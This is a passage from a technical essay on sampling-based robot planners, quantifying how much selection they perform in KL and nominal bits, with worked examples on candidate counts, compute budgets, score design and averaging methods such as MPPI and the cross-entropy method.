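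Persistent errors also accumulate in the world. In the 16-step task, suppose each action adds to progress and, independently, to strain on the motors, and that the score mistakenly rewards strain:

score = progress + √3 · strain.

The correlation between score and progress is 0.5, so 16 choices, each among 100 actions, raise total progress to 20.1, or 22 outcome bits. They also raise total strain to 34.7, which counts as 59 outcome bits because the unselected baseline would so rarely match it. Someone who saw only the results would conclude that the planner's main goal was to strain its motors. If the error were instead fresh random noise in every score, the executed actions would have about 18 KL bits rather than 83, and total strain would not increase.

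In *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction*, Li and colleagues measured the harm in a planner that replans. The task was to move a cube to a target position with a simulated robot. Increasing the number of candidates from 72 to 288 added two nominal bits but reduced the share of chosen plans that would work from 38% to 6%, even though every set of 288 contained at least one working plan. The planner also refits its proposal distribution, so this isn't a pure test of best-of-n.

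In a separate test with 48 sets of candidates, the chosen plan worked 29% of the time. Scoring the plans by the states they actually led to, instead of the predicted states, raised this to 50%, and ranking them by their true physical result raised it to 54%. Most of the avoidable failures therefore came from wrong predictions about the candidates. A new observation arrives too late to correct such a prediction, because by then the robot has executed the first part of the plan.

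## What do the sample counts of real planners amount to?

Published planners vary more in how often they choose a plan than in how many bits each choice takes. *Generative Predictive Control* (Kurtz and Burdick, 2025) ran predictive sampling on seven simulated machines, from a pendulum to a humanoid robot that has to get up off the floor, with 128 candidates every time. The table compares this planner with three others, and its KL column gives the largest KL divergence that n independent draws allow.

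| Planner | n | Horizon | Executed per plan | Plans made | Nominal bits | KL bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple agent, Rahtz and colleagues | 128 | 100 steps | 50 steps | 18 per 900-step episode | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Driving agent, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* | 15 | 15 steps | 4 steps | 250 per 1,000-step episode | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Predictive sampling, Kurtz and Burdick | 128 | 0.5 to 1 second | 0.02 to 0.03 seconds | 30 to 50 per second | 7.0 | 5.6 |
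| *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* | 1,000 | 10 steps | 1 step | 1 per step | 10.0 | 8.5 |

Over a full episode, the nominal total is 126 bits for the apple agent and 977 for the driving agent, although the driving agent compares far fewer plans at a time. Kurtz and Burdick tested most of their machines at 50 plans per second in ten-second runs, which at 7 bits per plan comes to 3,500 nominal bits per run. The pendulum and the humanoid both get this total, but a pendulum plan consists of 5 numbers and a humanoid plan of 69 (23 motors at three moments each). The 7 bits per plan therefore amount to 1.4 bits per number for the pendulum and 0.1 for the humanoid.

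The KL figure is different for the original version of predictive sampling, by Howell and colleagues, because one of its n candidates is the old plan. A baseline planner that picks one of the n candidates at random keeps the old plan with probability 1/n. If the old plan always wins, selection raises that probability to 1, and the divergence from the baseline is the full log₂ n bits. With 128 candidates, the planner can therefore reach 7 KL bits per round without ever changing its plan.

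A planner can also do well with no run-time selection. Kurtz and Burdick trained a neural network to propose plans, using a sampling planner's choices as examples. They then let the network control each machine directly with one proposal per step, which is a nominal count of zero bits. It matched or beat predictive sampling with 128 candidates on every machine except the humanoid, which it could not reliably get to stand up. A planner that drew 64 candidates from the network and 64 from a normal distribution got the humanoid to stand, and it matched or beat the other methods on all seven machines.

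The network's run-time count excludes the selection done during training. For a cart balancing two linked poles, training ran 50 rounds on 256 simulated carts, with 200 plans per cart per round, each chosen from 32 candidates. In total, training made 2.56 million choices among 82 million imagined candidates, and it took 17 minutes on a desktop graphics card.

### When only n changes

Rahtz and colleagues picked the apple agent's 128 candidates by grid search, together with its horizon and the number of actions it executes. Their account of the search gives the winning values and no scores for the others. But another of their figures allows a rough estimate of what more candidates would buy. Of the 500 random clips that they generated to train the first reward model, about 10 showed the agent eating an apple. If one plan in 50 leads to an apple, the chance that a batch contains at least one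 such plan is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

| Candidates | Chance of at least one apple plan | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28% | 13 points |
| 32 | 48% | 20 points |
| 64 | 73% | 25 points |
| 128 | 92% | 20 points |
| 256 | 99% | 7 points |

The seventh bit adds 20 percentage points here and the eighth only 7, so 128 is a sensible place to stop. The estimate is crude, because the clips were half as long as the agent's plans and a batch that contains a good plan helps only if the score picks it out. Still, it shows that on a task with a definite goal, the value of a doubling rises until the batch size is near the number of draws it takes to find one good plan, and then falls sharply.

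Measured curves also differ. The language-model experiment in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, which chose text block by block, is close to a replanning loop in which only n changes. Doubling the candidates per block from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16 raised the reward by 0.27, 0.18 and 0.14. The third gain was 52% of the first, but it would have been 74% if the gains followed the expected maximum of normal scores. In the cube-moving experiment of *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction*, two doublings of n made the chosen plans much worse. Neither experiment fits the constant gain per doubling that exponential scores would produce.

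Changing the proposals while n stays fixed can matter as much. *Motion Control of High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Systems with Hierarchical Model-Based Planning* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that controls a simulated human body with 700 muscles. The planner samples 64 candidates over a horizon of 0.3 seconds. It chooses 37 joint angles, and a simple formula computes the muscle commands from them. On a ten-metre walk it covered 9.5 metres on average, while a standard sampling planner that chose the muscle commands directly covered about 2.

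A sampling planner normally draws candidates around its previous plan, which is a bad starting point for a body that has begun to fall, so Wei and colleagues drew 10 of the 64 candidates around the body's current posture instead. When the body started out leaning far backwards, this version recovered significantly better than one that drew all 64 around the previous plan, although the nominal count is 6 bits for both.

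The score can make a similar difference. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, ran several sampling planners, including random shooting and predictive sampling, on pendulums that start out hanging down. The task score counts the moments at which the pendulum is within 0.1 radians of upright. All candidates tie at zero until one gets that close within the horizon. With this score alone, the controller failed to swing the pendulum up. Chung and colleagues added a second term, *empowerment*, which measures how many different future states the machine could still reach. This term distinguishes between plans long before any gets near the top. With the combined score, the controller succeeded at least as often as with either term alone.

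### Five candidates on a fixed budget

A computer that can simulate R plans per second can make R/n choices per second among n candidates each. More candidates make each choice stronger but leave time for fewer choices. With the KL formula for one choice, the ceiling on the total is

KL per second = R · (ln n − 1 + 1/n) / n nats.

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

n · (2 − ln n) = 2,

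which holds at n ≈ 4.9. The best whole number is 5, at 0.23 bits per simulated plan. With 128 candidates, the figure is 0.04. (The nominal count, log₂ n per choice, would favour three candidates.)

This is the right quantity to maximize when a planner whose proposals don't depend on the current state has to stabilize an unstable system. If the system needs at least 1 bit per second, a planner with 5 candidates per choice needs a computer that simulates at least 4.3 plans per second, and one with 128 candidates needs at least 23. A working controller would need a margin above these minimums.

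Elsewhere, the rule of five can be badly misleading. For example, suppose a robot should travel as far as possible in one second. Each plan is a single velocity, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre per second. The planner keeps the fastest of n plans, and the robot holds that velocity until the next plan is ready. The computer simulates 6,400 plans per second, as Kurtz and Burdick's planner does when it makes 50 choices per second.

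| n | Choices per second | KL bits per second | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,200 | 892 | 0.56 m |
| 5 | 1,280 | 1,495 | 1.16 m |
| 32 | 200 | 720 | 2.07 m |
| 128 | 50 | 278 | 2.59 m |
| 640 | 10 | 79 | 3.11 m |

The planner with 5 candidates uses the most bits and goes less than half as far as the one with 128. Its distance is the average of 1,280 velocities, and an average of choices among 5 is no better than a single choice among 5. Replanning more often instead narrows the spread of the unselected baseline. The baseline also averages 1,280 velocities, which nearly cancel, so it typically ends within 3 centimetres of its starting point, compared with 14 centimetres at 50 choices per second. The planner with 5 candidates is therefore many more standard deviations from its baseline, so its outcome bits are higher, as its KL bits are. The outcome bits come to about 1,250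 for n = 5 and about 250 for n = 128.

Five candidates would do best if shorter steps came with a wider spread of velocities. With about five times the spread, the baseline for n = 5 would wander as far as it does with n = 128, and the planner would cover 5.9 metres. But motors have a top speed, and a machine that receives a sharply different command every millisecond will mostly shake.

### Why designers choose more

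The budget formula assumes that a choice among 5 plans takes 5 times as long as simulating one, but Jordana and colleagues point out that parallel hardware can evaluate several samples without adding computation time. The apple agent's plans run on 50 machines, and a 15-second episode takes about 15 minutes to compute, or 50 seconds for each of its 18 choices. If each machine simulates one plan at a time, 128 plans take three batches of roughly 17 seconds. A choice among 50 plans would then take no longer than a choice among 5, and 150 plans no longer than 128, so filling a batch would yield more bits in the same time.

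How many simulations a planner can run at once depends on the system being simulated. Wei and colleagues write that they can run at most a few dozen simulations of the muscle model at once, so more candidates would not have fixed its slow reactions. They made time for more frequent planning by slowing the simulation, which can't be done with a real body. In most of their experiments the simulated body moves at 20% of real speed, which allows about five times as many plans per simulated second, and for a soccer kick it moves at 1%.

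Every choice also has fixed costs. The controller has to measure the state, start the simulations and send the command, however many candidates it compares. If these costs take as long as simulating c plans one after another, the total to maximize becomes

(ln n − 1 + 1/n) / (n + c).

The best n is then 13 for c = 10, 50 for c = 100 and about 275 for c = 1,000. Choosing among 128 candidates would be the best use of time at c ≈ 370.

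The planning horizon gives a third reason. A planner that looks S seconds ahead and replans m times per second has about m·S steps in each plan. If the steps are proposed independently and matter equally, the first one gets at most 1/(m·S) of the plan's KL bits. Over m choices per second, this adds up to

m · KL/(m·S) = KL/S.

The replanning rate cancels out of the limit on how many bits per second reach the executed actions. With a horizon of 0.8 seconds, that limit is 1.5 bits per second when n = 5 and 7 when n = 128. Tasks with late rewards need a long horizon, so they favour larger batches. A designer still has to replan often enough to react to disturbances.

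Howell and colleagues' planning updates take between 1 and 20 milliseconds, which is at the fast end of this range. Starting each round from the previous plan also reduces the need for large batches, because good choices carry over.

Designers can also use simulations to improve the score of each candidate. In one of Kurtz and Burdick's experiments, the planner that trained the network for a crane simulated every candidate in eight versions of the crane, with slightly different loads and joint friction. They list six candidates per choice, so each choice took 48 simulations. With only one version of the crane, 48 simulations could have compared 48 candidates, raising the nominal count from 2.6 bits to 5.6.

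Whether the trade was worth it depended on how accurate the model was and how the planner combined the eight results. The table shows how many seconds each trained network took to swing the crane's load to the same 50 targets.

| Scoring during training | Accurate model | Model with errors |
|---|---|---|
| One version of the crane | 106 | 165 |
| Average over eight versions | 103 | 184 |
| Average over the worst results of the eight | 133 | 139 |

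Scoring by the worst results made the crane slower when the model was accurate and faster when the model was inaccurate. Each figure comes from a single sequence of targets, so the 3-second difference in the first column means little, but the advantage with an inaccurate model is much larger.

### Planners that average their candidates

Two of the most common sampling planners, MPPI and the cross-entropy method, don't keep a single candidate. Kurtz and Burdick write both, along with predictive sampling, as versions of one update:

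new plan = old plan + weighted average of (candidate − old plan).

MPPI gives a candidate with cost J the weight e^(−J/λ), where λ is a temperature. The cross-entropy method gives the best few candidates equal weight and the rest none. Predictive sampling is MPPI with λ close to zero, so the lowest-cost candidate gets all the weight.

Averaging breaks the KL count. Suppose a planner draws n plans of d numbers each from a bell curve and takes their plain average without looking at the scores. The average has the same centre as a single draw, but its variance is n times smaller. The divergence between the two distributions is

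KL = (d/2) · (ln n − 1 + 1/n) nats.

The last bracket is exactly the KL formula for keeping the best of n. With plans of two numbers, a planner that ignores its scores and averages therefore gets the same KL figure as one that keeps the best candidate. With more numbers it gets a higher one. For 64 candidates and 37 numbers, as in Wei and colleagues' planner, the plain average comes to 85 bits, while keeping the best of 64 comes to 4.6. (Their planner gives more weight to better candidates and draws some of them around a different centre, so its own figure will differ.)

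When MPPI's temperature λ is 0, the planner keeps the best candidate. As λ grows, the weights become more equal and the scores matter less, until the planner averages the candidates equally and no longer selects. In the example with 37 numbers, the KL figure rises from 4.6 bits to 85 over the same range, even though the planner is selecting less.

The 85 bits do measure how tightly the plan is concentrated around the centre of the proposal distribution, and that concentration can be useful. Suppose the old plan is already ideal and a plan's error is its squared distance from the old plan, in units where each of the 37 numbers varies with a standard deviation of 1. A single random candidate then has an error of 37 on average, and the best of 64 still has an error of about 20. The plain average of all 64 has an error of 0.6. But if the old plan is bad, the plain average stays close to it, however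 many candidates are averaged.

A better baseline for such a planner keeps the weights but shuffles them among the candidates, so that it does the same amount of averaging without linking weight to score. For example, if a cross-entropy planner averages the best 8 of 64 candidates and the score rises steadily in one direction, its new plan lies on average 1.61 standard deviations along that direction. The shuffled version averages 8 random candidates, so its plan stays near zero, with a spread of 0.35. The divergence between the two distributions of plans is about 15 bits.

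That is more than three times the 4.6 bits for keeping the single best of 64, even though the single best candidate lies further along, at 2.34 standard deviations. As with the robot that replans 1,280 times per second, the count is higher because the baseline hardly moves. A designer can use the shuffled baseline to check whether an averaging planner's scores have any effect, or to compare two settings that average to the same degree. A designer who wants to compare an averaging planner with one that keeps a single candidate has to look at what each achieves.
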